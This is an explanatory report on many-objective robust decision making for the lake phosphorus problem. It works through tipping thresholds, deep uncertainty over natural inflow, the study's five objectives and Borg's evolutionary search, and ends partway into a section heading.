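# Many-objective robust decision making for ecosystems with uncertain thresholds

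## The lake problem and the two kinds of uncertainty

Many-objective robust decision making (MORDM) is a procedure for choosing a plan when several goals conflict and the people involved can't agree on probabilities. An analyst builds a simulation model of the system and uses a search algorithm to look for plans that trade the goals off against one another. The analyst then simulates each plan again under many other assumptions about the unknowns and looks for plans whose results stay acceptable. Engineers had already used MORDM to plan city water supplies and design aircraft when Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, applied it to an ecosystem that can collapse.

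Singh and colleagues use the lake problem, in which an imaginary town decides how much phosphorus to release into a nearby lake each year. The activities that release phosphorus bring in income, but above a certain phosphorus level the lake turns murky by itself, and the town loses its fishing and its tourists. In *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw describe such lakes as both a resource and a waste sink, two services that conflict. Singh and colleagues treat the lake as a proxy for a wider class of problems that includes fishery collapse and abrupt climate change. The lake problem is also a common test bed for planning methods. In *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, Eker and Kwakkel (2018) cite five studies from 2015 to 2017 that use it.

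### Clear water and murky water

Farmers spread phosphorus, a plant nutrient, as fertilizer, and rain washes part of it off the fields into rivers and lakes. Ecologists call a lake with little phosphorus and clear water oligotrophic, and one with a lot of phosphorus and frequent algal blooms eutrophic. The change from clear to murky is called eutrophication. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) describes it as the most widespread water quality problem in the United States. The algae can be toxic, and periods of low oxygen kill fish.

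*Shallow Lake Economics Run Deep* (Wagener, 2009) describes several feedbacks that keep a murky lake murky, in lakes up to three metres deep. A moderate rise in nutrients lets large water plants grow. A further rise feeds algae, which cloud the water and coat the leaves, and the plants die for lack of light. Tiny animals that graze on algae hide among the plants by day, so when the plants die, fish eat more of these animals and the algae multiply further. The plants also hold the sediment in place, so the lake bottom stirs up more easily without them. Cutting phosphorus at this point does not bring the plants back quickly, because the water is still too dark for them.

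### The model

The lake problem compresses all of this into one equation for the phosphorus level X in the water, which the analyst updates once a year:

X(t+1) = X(t) + a(t) + X(t)^q / (1 + X(t)^q) − b·X(t) + ε(t)

Here a(t) is the town's release in year t, the only quantity the town controls. The last term, ε(t), is natural inflow. The term b·X(t) is removal, the fraction b of its phosphorus that the lake loses each year through outflow, settling to the bottom and uptake by living things. The remaining term is recycling, mainly the return of phosphorus from the sediment to the water. All quantities are dimensionless, so a release of 0.02 does not correspond to any number of kilograms.

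Recycling gives the model its tipping behaviour. With q = 2, recycling is only about 0.01 at X = 0.1, but it rises steeply to 0.2 at X = 0.5 and 0.5 at X = 1, then levels off towards 1. A higher q makes the rise steeper. Removal grows linearly with X, and with b = 0.42 it is 0.042, 0.21 and 0.42 at the same three levels. At X = 0.1, the lake therefore loses phosphorus about four times as fast as the sediment returns it. At X = 0.5 the two rates nearly cancel, and at X = 1 recycling is larger.

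Economists often write the same equation in continuous time, as Wagener does, and *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) still gives it as the basic equation of the lake problem. The sources interpret the terms slightly differently, but the arithmetic is the same. Wagener reads b as the rate of settling alone and the curved term as a stand-in for all the lake's feedbacks, including the loss of plants and grazers.

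### Where the lake tips

The tipping threshold is the phosphorus level above which the lake moves to the murky state by itself. Suppose first that nothing flows in. The level then stays constant wherever recycling equals removal:

X² / (1 + X²) = bX

One solution is X = 0, the perfectly clear lake. Dividing by X and rearranging gives bX² − X + b = 0, so the other two are

X = (1 ± √(1 − 4b²)) / (2b)

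With b = 0.42 these are 0.5445 and 1.836. Below 0.5445 removal exceeds recycling and the lake clears. Between the two values recycling is larger, so phosphorus builds up to 1.836, where removal equals recycling again. The tipping threshold at zero inflow is therefore 0.5445. The script *optimization_lake_model_dps.py* (2017) in the EMA Workbench, a Python toolkit for this kind of analysis, solves the same equation numerically. Singh and colleagues use a rounder critical level of 0.5.

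A lake with a steady inflow L, natural and human together, has a lower threshold, because the inflow does part of the work of pushing the level up. The level now stays constant where removal minus recycling equals L:

bX − X² / (1 + X²) = L

As X rises from zero, the left side rises to a peak and then falls, crossing zero at X = 0.5445. Each inflow below the peak therefore matches two levels of X under 0.5445. A clear lake settles at the lower level, and the higher level is the threshold. The following values solve the equation for b = 0.42 and q = 2. They were calculated for this report, as were the other worked figures for this equation below.

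| Constant total inflow per year | Clear lake settles at | Tipping threshold | Murky lake settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.545 | 1.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.500 | 1.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.055 | 0.453 | 1.92 |
| 0.03 | 0.091 | 0.400 | 1.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.143 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| 0.0464 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 2.02 |

The critical level of 0.5 is correct for an inflow of 0.01 but too high for any larger inflow. A lake at 0.45 that keeps receiving 0.03 a year would count as safe, although it is already moving toward the murky state. If part of that inflow comes from the town, cutting its releases promptly can still prevent the shift, because the threshold rises as inflow falls. If all of it is natural, changing the town's releases will not help.

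The last row gives the largest constant inflow at which a clear state exists. This inflow equals the peak of the left side (removal minus recycling), where the slope is zero and b = 2X / (1 + X²)². For b = 0.42, the peak is at X ≈ 0.234 and its height is about 0.046. A larger inflow exceeds removal minus recycling at every level below the murky one, so phosphorus rises until it reaches that level.

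Natural inflow uses up part of this allowance. Singh and colleagues consider average natural inflows of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Subtracting each from 0.0464 leaves the town a constant release of at most about 0.036, 0.026 or 0.016. A town that does not know which average applies cannot determine its safe release to within a factor of two. These figures are upper limits because they assume the same inflow every year. At the limit, the clear level and the threshold coincide, so the smallest extra inflow in a wet year tips the lake.

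Tipping can also be slow. In the model, a lake that starts with no phosphorus and receives 0.05 a year, slightly more than the limit, reaches a level of 0.18 after ten years, 0.26 after thirty and 0.46 after fifty. The level passes 0.5 in year 52 and reaches 1.3 by year 60. For most of that time the lake looks like one with a safe inflow, so a record of the early decades would give little sign that the release was too high.

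### Lakes that recover and lakes that do not

Whether a murky lake can become clear again depends on b. The square root in the solution for zero inflow is real only if b is at most 0.5. In such lakes, recycling alone is enough to sustain a murky state, so the lake stays murky even if all inflow stops. Ecologists call these lakes irreversible because cutting phosphorus input cannot restore them without some other intervention. The model lake, with b = 0.42, is irreversible.

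The steepest slope of the recycling term X² / (1 + X²) is 3√3/8, about 0.65. If b is above that value, recycling never rises faster than removal, so each inflow corresponds to exactly one level. Such a lake is reversible, meaning it follows its inflow up and down and has no tipping threshold. Wagener gives the same two limits.

Lakes with b between 0.5 and 0.65 are hysteretic, meaning they can recover from a collapse, but only after a far deeper cut in inflow than would have prevented it. In Wagener's example, where b = 0.52, the lake tips when constant inflow exceeds about 0.074 and clears only when inflow falls below about 0.020. If natural inflow alone is 0.03, the town cannot reach that lower threshold, and the collapse is as irreversible for the town as it would be in a lake with b = 0.42.

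Singh and colleagues chose an irreversible lake, a condition they expect mostly in shallow lakes, in phosphorus-rich regions and after long periods of extreme input. In the lecture *Ecological Economics of Water Quality*, Carpenter reports that restoration is likely to succeed in deep lakes that flush quickly and hold little phosphorus in their sediment. Attempts have so far failed in some lakes with slow flushing, oxygen-poor bottom water or phosphorus-rich mud. Setting b = 0.42 therefore puts the town in the hardest case, where it cannot reverse a mistake.

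### What the model was for

The equation comes from Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*. They wanted to know how much phosphorus a lake should receive when the activities that pollute it earn profits but the lake's services lose value as the water turns murky. Their model has one state variable, the phosphorus level, and one control variable, the phosphorus input. They used it to calculate the input policy that maximizes discounted net benefit, the sum of profits and the value of lake services, with later years counting for less.

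Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock then compared planners who treat the lake as perfectly predictable with planners who allow for random weather, delays between a decision and its effect, or uncertain lake parameters. The planners who assumed a predictable lake usually recommended higher inputs. Because all three complications occur in practice, Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock concluded that input targets should be lower than those from traditional deterministic models, even for a manager who cares only about economic benefit. They suggested that the pattern might extend to acid deposition and the greenhouse effect.

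This is because the losses are lopsided. If the town releases slightly too little phosphorus, it loses a little income each year, but if it releases slightly too much, it can lose the lake. A planner can therefore go close to the limit if its exact value is known, but should otherwise leave a margin. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock derived this caution from ordinary maximization of expected benefit, without a special rule for robustness. Their method does require probabilities for the variability, which are hard to obtain. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson wrote that uncertainties dominate the same analysis even where decades of high-quality data exist. They also pointed out that the policy with the best average remains "a gamble, not a sure thing", because a single run of years can still end badly.

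### Strategies, states of the world and expected utility

A strategy is a complete plan of releases over the planning period, or a rule that determines them. In Singh and colleagues' study, the planning period is a hundred years and the town can change its release every five years, so a strategy is a list of twenty numbers. A state of the world specifies everything that is uncertain, so that an analyst can simulate a strategy under it. If only natural inflow is uncertain, a state of the world is one series of a hundred yearly inflows. Eker and Kwakkel call this a scenario, and note that other authors use "state of the world" or "case".

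Utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is. Singh and colleagues calculate it for year t in state of the world i as

u(t,i) = α·a(t) − β·X(t,i)²

with α = 0.4 for the benefit of releasing phosphorus and β = 0.08 for the damage from phosphorus in the water. They add up the years with a discount factor δ = 0.98 to get the value of the whole period, V(i) = Σ δ^t · u(t,i). A year half a century away thus carries about 36 percent of the weight of the present one. The expected utility of a strategy is the probability-weighted average of these values over all states of the world:

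EU = Σ p(i)·V(i)

If the analyst draws N states of the world at random from an agreed distribution, each has probability 1/N, and expected utility (EU) is the plain average of utility across them. Expected-utility maximization (MEU) means choosing the strategy with the highest EU.

Suppose natural inflow is 0.02 and the town releases 0.02, for a total of 0.04. In the clear state the lake sits at 0.143, and each year yields 0.4 × 0.02 − 0.08 × 0.143², or about 0.0064. In the murky state it sits at 2.0, and the same release yields −0.312. Before discounting, one murky year cancels the gains of 49 clear ones. The best steady release for this lake is nevertheless higher, about 0.025, and yields about 0.0071 a year. It brings the total inflow to 0.0446, which is 96 percent of the limit. If natural inflow is 0.02 every year, a planner who maximizes utility will keep the lake that close to the limit.

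### Well-characterized and deep uncertainty

Uncertainty is well characterized when everyone agrees on one probability distribution that describes it. In the lake problem, this could be a single lognormal distribution for natural inflow, with a known mean and spread. (A lognormal variable is always positive and has a longer tail above its typical value than below.) Next year's inflow is still uncertain, but everyone agrees on how likely different amounts are. Singh and colleagues draw 10,000 states of the world from such a distribution, so each strategy has one expected utility that all parties can check.

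Deep uncertainty means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, one probability distribution, one model or one measure of success. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty*, call these parameter, model and objective uncertainty, respectively. For the lake, Singh and colleagues take the case where the parties agree that natural inflow is lognormal but do not agree on its mean or spread. They draw 10,000 states of the world from each of nine distributions, 90,000 in all.

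The difference matters because a strategy now has nine expected utilities, and the strategy that is best under one distribution can do very badly under another. The steady release of about 0.025 in the example above is close to ideal if natural inflow averages 0.02. If inflow averages 0.03, total input is nearly 0.055. If the lake starts without phosphorus and inflow doesn't vary from year to year, its phosphorus level passes 0.5 in year 31, and after that no cut in releases can restore the lake.

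Averaging over the nine distributions, with a weight of one ninth for each, would restore a single expected utility. But the weights would themselves be a probability judgement, and under deep uncertainty the parties lack or dispute that judgement. A farmer who thinks lower inflows are more likely and an angler who fears higher ones have no common set of weights to use.

Singh and colleagues call their nine distributions a simple case of deep uncertainty. The case is simple in that only the natural inflow varies, while the lake equation and the values of b, q, α, β and δ stay fixed. People could also disagree about the model and the measure of success. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* describes a fuller lake model with separate equations for phosphorus in the water, phosphorus in the sediment and the loading from the surrounding land, and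 two experts might disagree about whether the town needs it. Residents who fish and residents who farm would be unlikely to agree on β.

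## Setting up the problem: the steps, the goals and the uncertain factors

### From robust decision making to MORDM

Many-objective robust decision making (MORDM) grew out of robust decision making (RDM), which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in 2003 in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation book on long-term policy. In RDM the analyst simulates a handful of candidate plans under many states of the world, rather than starting from a forecast, and looks for the conditions in which the plans fail.

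*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* divides RDM into four steps. First, the analyst and the parties define the system, its uncertain factors, the available actions and the results that matter. Second, the analyst runs the model across the uncertain factors for each candidate plan. In the third step, scenario discovery, a statistical algorithm uses the runs to identify the conditions under which a plan does badly. For a lake, it might find that a plan fails whenever average natural inflow exceeds some level. Fourth, the analyst compares the plans goal by goal, then revises them and repeats the cycle until one gives acceptable results in as many states of the world as possible.

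RDM needs a list of candidate plans from the start. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020) point out in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* that such a list is hard to write when several goals conflict. Hadjimichael, Gold and colleagues (2020) report in *Rhodium* that several researchers have argued that a prepared list can leave out innovative plans and hide the trade-offs between goals. Stress-testing cannot correct this, because it only examines plans already on the list.

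Kasprzyk, Nataraj, Reed and Lempert (2013), in *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change*, closed this gap by adding a computer search before the stress test. Reed later worked on the lake study. The search optimizes several goals at once under one baseline description of the uncertainties and returns a set of plans that make different trade-offs among them. The rest of the procedure is RDM. Their test case was urban water supply, and Singh and colleagues report that including robustness as a criterion changed both the problem formulation the analysts preferred and the set of plans available.

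In 2007, before MORDM existed, Lempert and Collins did a robustness analysis of the lake problem with a single measure of success. Singh and colleagues present their study as an extension of that work, adding a systematic way to generate strategies from several goals.

### Six steps and the ways back

Singh and colleagues break MORDM into six steps:

1. The analyst asks the stakeholders, in surveys or interviews, about their goals, the decisions open to them, the constraints, the uncertain factors and the model of the system.
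2. The analyst draws up several formulations of the problem, with different goals, decisions or descriptions of the uncertainty.
3. The analyst searches for strategies under well-characterized uncertainty and shows the stakeholders the trade-offs, and the stakeholders pick one or more candidates.
4. The stakeholders state their performance requirements, the minimum results they will accept.
5. The analyst works out how often each strategy meets these requirements under well-characterized uncertainty.
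6. The analyst repeats the test under deep uncertainty.

If no strategy is acceptable at step 3, the analyst returns to step 2 and changes the formulation. If few or no strategies pass at step 5 or step 6, the analyst can return to step 2, or to step 4, where the stakeholders relax their requirements. After the town adopts a strategy, it monitors the lake, and the process can start again if the stakeholders' goals change.

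People set their requirements after seeing the trade-offs, so that they know what they would have to give up to meet each one. A resident who at first asks for the cleanest possible lake may ask for less after seeing how much income would be lost to make the water slightly clearer.

Other accounts, including those by Eker and Kwakkel and by Hadjimichael and colleagues, have four steps, ending with scenario discovery or a sensitivity analysis. The six-step version has no scenario discovery. The lake study did not need it because only the mean and spread of the natural inflow were uncertain, and separate plots for nine inflow distributions were enough to show where a strategy fails.

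If the stakeholders can lower a requirement whenever no strategy passes, some strategy will eventually count as robust, so a report of a robust strategy means little without the history of the requirements. In the lake study, Singh and colleagues instead tightened the phosphorus limit before the last step because the strategies found by the search had all met the original limit. Going back to step 2 can also take a lot of work. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* notes that RDM assumes substantial agreement about the system under study, and that revising the scope is hard once the analysts have built models to fit it.

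The lake study also had no stakeholders to consult, so Singh and colleagues invented five groups of residents and gave each one a goal. The study therefore demonstrates the calculations in every step, but not the interviews or the bargaining.

For step 2, they wrote three formulations. In the first, the town maximizes utility and ignores all uncertainty. In the second, it maximizes expected utility under one inflow distribution, which is ordinary MEU. In the third, it pursues all five goals at once under the same distribution.

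### Twenty releases

In all three formulations the town fixes all twenty releases at the start and cannot react to what it later observes in the lake, a limitation that Singh and colleagues acknowledge. They gave the releases a precision of 0.01, which is coarse for this lake because the largest safe steady releases (0.036, 0.026 and 0.016 for the three average inflows) are only 0.01 apart.

Even so, there are too many possible strategies to pick out the promising ones by hand. In EMA Workbench's *optimization_lake_model_intertemporal.py*, a later script for the same problem with a separate release every year, each release can vary between 0 and 0.1. If the town chose releases in steps of 0.01, it would have 11 options each time, or about 7 × 10²⁰ strategies over twenty releases.

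The five-year blocks also mean that a single decision can have lasting consequences. Suppose the lake starts without phosphorus, natural inflow is a steady 0.02, and the town releases 0.1 a year in the first block. After five years the lake's phosphorus level is 0.44, just below the tipping threshold of 0.453 for that inflow, and the lake can still recover if the town stops releasing phosphorus. If natural inflow is 0.03, the level reaches 0.49, well above the threshold of 0.400 for that inflow, and the lake turns murky even if the town releases nothing for the other 95 years.

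### Five goals

The formulas below use the yearly utility from the lake model, u(t,i) = 0.4·a(t) − 0.08·X(t,i)². The index i numbers the N states of the world, and T is the planning period of 100 years.

**Expected utility** (maximize) is the average discounted value of the whole period, with δ = 0.98:

O1 = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ δ^t · u(t,i)

**Average phosphorus** (minimize) stands for residents or regulators who care only about the state of the lake:

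O2 = (1/(N·T)) Σᵢ Σₜ X(t,i)

**Utility of present stakeholders** (maximize) is the average utility of the first year:

O3 = (1/N) Σᵢ u(1,i)

**Utility of future stakeholders** (maximize) is the undiscounted sum over years 50 to 100:

O4 = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ₌₅₀…₁₀₀ u(t,i)

**Reliability** (maximize) is the share of all simulated years in which phosphorus stays below the critical level of 0.5:

O5 = (1/(N·T)) Σᵢ Σₜ θ(t,i), where θ = 1 if X(t,i) < 0.5 and 0 otherwise

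Reliability is also a constraint: the search rejects any strategy that scores below 0.9.

The first-year goal depends almost entirely on the first release. The lake holds little phosphorus at the start, so the goal is close to 0.4 times that release, and it is highest when the town releases as much as it can. The present generation in this model is therefore an extreme case, because it has no interest in year 2.

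Reliability measures the share of clear years across all simulated lakes, so it does not show how many lakes tip. If every simulated lake tips in year 92, reliability is 0.91 and the strategy satisfies the constraint, even though the lake is lost in every state of the world. Reliability is also 0.91 if 9 percent of the lakes are murky throughout and the rest never tip. These outcomes are very different when the damage is irreversible. The weakness mattered little here because every strategy the search returned had a reliability above 0.98.

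None of the five goals covers anything after year 100. Suppose a lake has settled at 0.143, with a natural inflow of 0.02 and a release of 0.02. If the town raises its release to 0.1 for the last five years, the undiscounted utility of those years rises from 0.032 to 0.159. Average phosphorus over the century rises by less than 0.01, and reliability is still perfect because phosphorus only reaches 0.46 in year 100. In year 101 it passes 0.56, and the lake becomes permanently eutrophic. A planner who used these formulas for a real lake would need to add a goal or constraint for the lake's condition at the end of the century.

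Singh and colleagues considered eight goals and dropped three. One of the three was a maximin goal, after the philosopher John Rawls, which would maximize utility in the worst state of the world. They dropped it because it was hard to optimize and depended too much on how they represented the uncertainty. A lognormal variable has no upper limit, so a larger random sample usually contains a worse extreme. Under the baseline inflow distribution, the largest yearly inflow is typically about 0.028 in 100 simulated centuries and about 0.031 in 10,000. A maximin planner would therefore become more cautious as the analyst ran more simulations.

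The other two were discounted income from releases and discounted losses from murky water, which together make up the utility function. Losses closely tracked average phosphorus, and splitting utility would have removed the standard MEU goal from the comparison.

Later studies changed the list of goals. *Confronting tipping points* (2015) has four: economic benefit, phosphorus in the lake, the probability of staying below the threshold, and the probability of having to cut releases drastically in a given year. Bartholomew and Kwakkel use a similar set, but their utility is only the discounted income 0.4·a(t), without the damage term, so it is not comparable with utility in the 2015 study. They measure the stability of releases as inertia, the share of years in which the release changes by less than 0.01. The example script in EMA Workbench instead maximizes the share of years in which the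 release changes by more than 0.02, which rewards abrupt changes.

### Why the goals stay separate

An analyst could combine the five goals into one score by weighting each. Singh and colleagues object that the weights then fix the compromise before anyone has seen the alternatives. The utility function already contains such a weight, the 0.08 on phosphorus damage. With this weight and a steady natural inflow of 0.02, the best steady release is about 0.025. Doubling the weight lowers the best release to 0.022, and multiplying the weight by five lowers it to 0.013. A resident who sees only the final answer cannot tell how much it depends on the weight.

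Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose three strategies are scored from 0 to 1 on income and water quality. A scores 1 on income and 0 on water quality, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both goals, so C belongs on the trade-off curve. With weight w on income and 1 − w on water quality, the weighted sum is w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.4 for C. Either A or B always has a sum of at least 0.5, so C never wins. This happens wherever the trade-off curve bends inward, a shape called non-convex. Marangoni et al. (2021) list handling non-convexities among the advantages of multi-objective methods for climate policy.

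An analyst can trace a trade-off curve by repeating the optimization with different weights, but each run finds only one point. With weights in steps of 0.1, two goals need 11 runs, three need 66 and five need 1,001. MORDM uses a search algorithm that looks for the whole set of points in one run.

Other studies give some support for keeping goals separate. Woodruff, Reed and Simpson used ten separate goals to design aircraft and, as Singh and colleagues report, found two families of designs that had not appeared in earlier formulations with heavily combined goals. White, Halpern and Kappel studied how wind farms, fisheries and whale watching could share the sea. Mapping the trade-offs prevented losses of more than a million dollars and, by their estimate, added more than ten billion in value. It also showed that some of the expected conflicts were weak. They mapped the trade-offs by varying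 weights, so their result supports examining trade-offs but not a particular way of finding them.

The case for a single utility function is still substantial. Singh and colleagues credit MEU with "simple and intuitive axiomatic foundations", meaning that the rule follows from a few plausible conditions on consistent choice. A single function ranks every strategy, and its weights are explicit, so a critic can change the 0.08 and see how the ranking responds. Keeping the goals separate only postpones the weighing, because the town must eventually choose one strategy. By choosing it over similar strategies, the town accepts some rate of exchange between income and clear water, perhaps without stating it.

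The five goals also overlap. Phosphorus damage already lowers utility through the term 0.08·X², and the utilities of present and future stakeholders repeat parts of the sum in O1, though future utility is not discounted. The other four goals would add nothing if the utility function described every resident correctly, but they are useful because residents disagree about the weight on phosphorus, the discount factor or how bad it is to lose the lake.

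Singh and colleagues hypothesize that people choose better when they see the trade-offs, but say they know of no formal study in judgment and decision making that tests this.

### Nine inflow distributions

The baseline distribution for natural inflow in the 2015 study has a mean of 0.02. Singh and colleagues set this mean at half the average pollution inflow under the strategy from their single-objective optimization. They varied the mean and spread in equal steps above and below the baseline, giving three means (0.01, 0.02 and 0.03) and three spreads for each mean.

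Their account of the spreads is inconsistent. The table of parameters gives them as 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵·⁵ and 10⁻⁵ and labels them standard deviations, while the text and the caption of the matching figure speak of variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The two readings describe very different lakes:

| Value in the table | Standard deviation if the value is a variance | Share of a 0.02 mean | Share if the value is itself a standard deviation |
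|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0010 | 5% | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁵·⁵ | 0.0018 | 9% | 0.016% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0032 | 16% | 0.05% |

Later work supports the variance reading. Bartholomew and Kwakkel use a standard deviation of 0.0017 for their reference case, close to the square root of 10⁻⁵·⁵, and EMA Workbench has the same default in its script with yearly releases. The default in EMA Workbench's *lake_models.py* is 0.001, the square root of 10⁻⁶. Both scripts convert the mean m and standard deviation s into the parameters of a lognormal distribution by the same formulas:

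log-mean = ln(m² / √(s² + m²)), log-standard deviation = √(ln(1 + s²/m²))

The code is not entirely reliable. In *lake_models.py* the comments beside the standard deviation and the discount factor are swapped, and another EMA Workbench script has a reference value of 0.01, outside its own range of 0.001 to 0.005. But the results of the 2015 study agree with the code that the table almost certainly lists variances. Singh and colleagues found that the spread affected outcomes when the mean was 0.03. If the listed values were standard deviations, the variations would be only a few hundredths of a percent, which could hardly have had that effect. Anyone who repeats the study with 10⁻⁵·⁵ as the standard deviation will simulate a lake with practically no variation in its weather, where strategies close to the limit look safer than they are.

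If the inflows in a series are independent from year to year, as they are in the later code, years of high and low inflow mostly cancel out over a century. Even with the widest spread, the century average of a series has a standard deviation of only about 0.0003. Almost every series from a distribution with mean 0.03 therefore averages between 0.029 and 0.031, and no series from a distribution with mean 0.02 comes near that range. The 90,000 states of the world fall into three groups of 30,000, separated by average inflow, so the deep uncertainty in this study is mostly about which of three averages is the true one. The mean of each distribution stays the same for the whole century, so no state of the world includes a steady rise in inflow, for instance from a wetter climate.

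### What the choice of uncertain factors leaves out

Later versions of the lake problem treat five factors as deeply uncertain. Bartholomew and Kwakkel list the same ranges for these factors as the EMA Workbench script that replicates the lake study by Quinn, Reed and Keller (2017), *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management*.

| Factor | Value in the 2015 study | Range in later versions |
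|---|---|---|
| Removal rate b | 0.42 | 0.1 to 0.45 |
| Recycling exponent q | 2 | 2 to 4.5 |
| Mean natural inflow | 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of inflow | 0.0010, 0.0018 or 0.0032 | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| Discount factor δ | 0.98 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

Bartholomew and Kwakkel draw 10,000 combinations of the uncertain factors by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into equal slices and takes one value from each. They then simulate each combination with many random inflow series. This separates the deep uncertainty about the factors from the well-characterized uncertainty about yearly weather.

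The removal rate, b, matters at least as much as the natural inflow. With b = 0.42 and a natural inflow of 0.02, the town can release at most about 0.026 a year. If b is 10 percent lower, at 0.378, the limit falls to 0.017. That is about the same reduction as a 50 percent rise in natural inflow, from 0.02 to 0.03, would cause. Singh and colleagues test their strategies against errors in the inflow but acknowledge that they left out uncertainty about the lake's parameters, so a strategy they call robust may still fail because of a small error in b.

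A wider range of factors brings a different difficulty. The lakes at the corners of the range have little in common, as the equation shows when solved for constant inflow:

| b | q | Tipping threshold at zero inflow | Largest constant total inflow that keeps the lake clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.026 |
| 0.42 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.046 |
| 0.42 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.17 |

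No strategy can keep the lake with b = 0.1 and q = 2 below its threshold. Even the smallest mean inflow in the range, 0.01, is four times what the lake can absorb, and it passes its threshold in year 13 without any release from the town. The lake with b = 0.42 and q = 4.5 stays below its threshold under every strategy, because even the largest release, 0.1, and the largest mean inflow, 0.05, add up to only 0.15, which is less than it can absorb. The share of states in which a strategy succeeds therefore depends partly on how many lakes of each kind the ranges contain. Such shares can rank strategies tested on the same sample, but the difference between a share of 60 percent in one study and 90 percent in another may reflect only different ranges.

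The reference case is also near the edge of these ranges. Its value for b, 0.42, is higher than about nine tenths of the range, and its value for q, 2, is the lowest in the range. The search therefore optimizes for a lake with fast removal and gradual recycling, while the stress test consists mostly of lakes with slower removal and steeper recycling.

Unlike the other four factors, the discount factor δ describes how much people care about later years, not how the lake behaves. A year 50 years from now has 2.7 percent of the present year's weight when δ = 0.93, and 61 percent when δ = 0.99. When an analyst samples δ along with b, a strategy can fail its utility requirement even when the lake is healthy, only because the sampled δ gives later years little weight.

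Even the wider set contains only irreversible lakes. A lake with q = 2 is irreversible if b is at most 0.5, the limit is higher for larger q, and b never exceeds 0.45 in the set. A strategy that does well across all 10,000 combinations has therefore not been tested on a lake that could recover, where a bolder plan might be worth the risk. All the combinations also use the same form of the lake equation.

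## Searching for trade-offs between the goals

The town has five separate goals, and no single strategy is best for all of them, because the strategy with the highest utility is not the one with the cleanest lake. Step 3 of MORDM therefore searches for every strategy that is not plainly worse than another. A strategy is plainly worse if another is at least as good on all five goals and better on at least one.

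### Dominance

One strategy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose the town has only two goals, a high yearly utility and a low phosphorus level, and natural inflow is a steady 0.02. Solving the lake equation for four steady releases gives:

| Release per year | Phosphorus level | Utility per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.0033 |
| 0.020 | 0.143 | 0.0064 |
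| 0.025 | 0.191 | 0.0071 |
| 0.026 | 0.211 | 0.0068 |

A release of 0.026 leaves more phosphorus in the lake than 0.025 and yields less utility, so 0.025 dominates it. None of the other three dominates another, because each higher release gives more utility but leaves more phosphorus. The Pareto front consists of the strategies that no other possible strategy dominates. A search can only compare strategies it has tried, so it returns an approximation of the front, called the Pareto-approximate set.

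Dominance eliminates fewer strategies as the number of goals grows. If the town adds first-year utility as a third goal, 0.026 returns to the front because it earns the town slightly more than 0.025 in the first year, when the lake is still clean. In Singh and colleagues' study, no strategy in the final set dominates another on all five goals, but some drop out when only two goals are compared. A strategy can stay on a five-goal front by being the best on one goal and very poor on the other four.

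### How an evolutionary search works

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random strategies. For the lake, each strategy is a list of twenty releases. The computer simulates the lake under each strategy and records the strategy's score on every goal.

The algorithm then creates new strategies by varying existing ones. It might take the first eight releases from one list and the last twelve from another, or blend the two lists, and then change a few numbers at random. The computer simulates each new strategy and scores it in the same way.

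Borg then selects which strategies to keep. If a new strategy dominates a member of the population, it replaces that member, and if some member dominates the new strategy, Borg discards it. If neither is the case, the new strategy replaces a random member. Any strategy that violates a constraint, here the minimum reliability of 0.9, loses to one that meets it. The population gradually improves, but because replacement is partly random, it can also lose good strategies. Borg therefore keeps a separate archive of the best strategies found so far, and the final archive is the Pareto-approximate set.

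The algorithm needs only the scores, so it works even though the lake equation has a threshold where the results change abruptly. Singh and colleagues point out that a search with five goals also solves the 5 problems with one of those goals, the 10 with two, the 10 with three and the 5 with four.

### What Borg adds

Singh and colleagues used Borg, an algorithm that Hadka and Reed (2013), in *Borg*, assembled from several existing ideas.

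Borg's archive uses a set resolution for each goal to divide the possible scores into boxes, and it keeps at most one strategy per box. If the resolution for phosphorus is 0.01, levels of 0.121 and 0.127 fall in the same interval. When two strategies share an interval on every goal, the archive keeps the one closer to the best corner of their box. Ward's *Lake Problem Diagnostics* sets the resolution at 0.01 for two goals and 0.0001 for the other two, in a version of the lake problem with four goals and a separate release in each of a hundred years. The size of the final set depends on these settings, and a finer grid would have given the town more strategies to look at without revealing any new kind of trade-off.

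Most evolutionary algorithms have one operator, a fixed method for making new strategies out of old ones. Borg has six and uses each in proportion to how many of the strategies in the archive it produced. An operator that produced 60 of 100 archived strategies will make about 60 percent of the new ones. The analyst does not need to know in advance which operator suits the problem, and the mix can change as the search proceeds.

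Borg also restarts when progress stalls. It counts progress only when a new strategy reaches a box that dominates an old one, so small improvements within a box do not count. To restart, the algorithm adjusts the population's size and refills it, partly with altered copies of archived strategies. This helps the search leave a region where every small change makes things worse but better strategies exist elsewhere.

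Hadka and Reed compared Borg with six leading algorithms on 33 versions of 18 standard test problems and found that it matched or beat the others on most versions. They ran each algorithm with many different settings, so the result does not depend on one particular choice of settings.

### Scoring strategies on a sample

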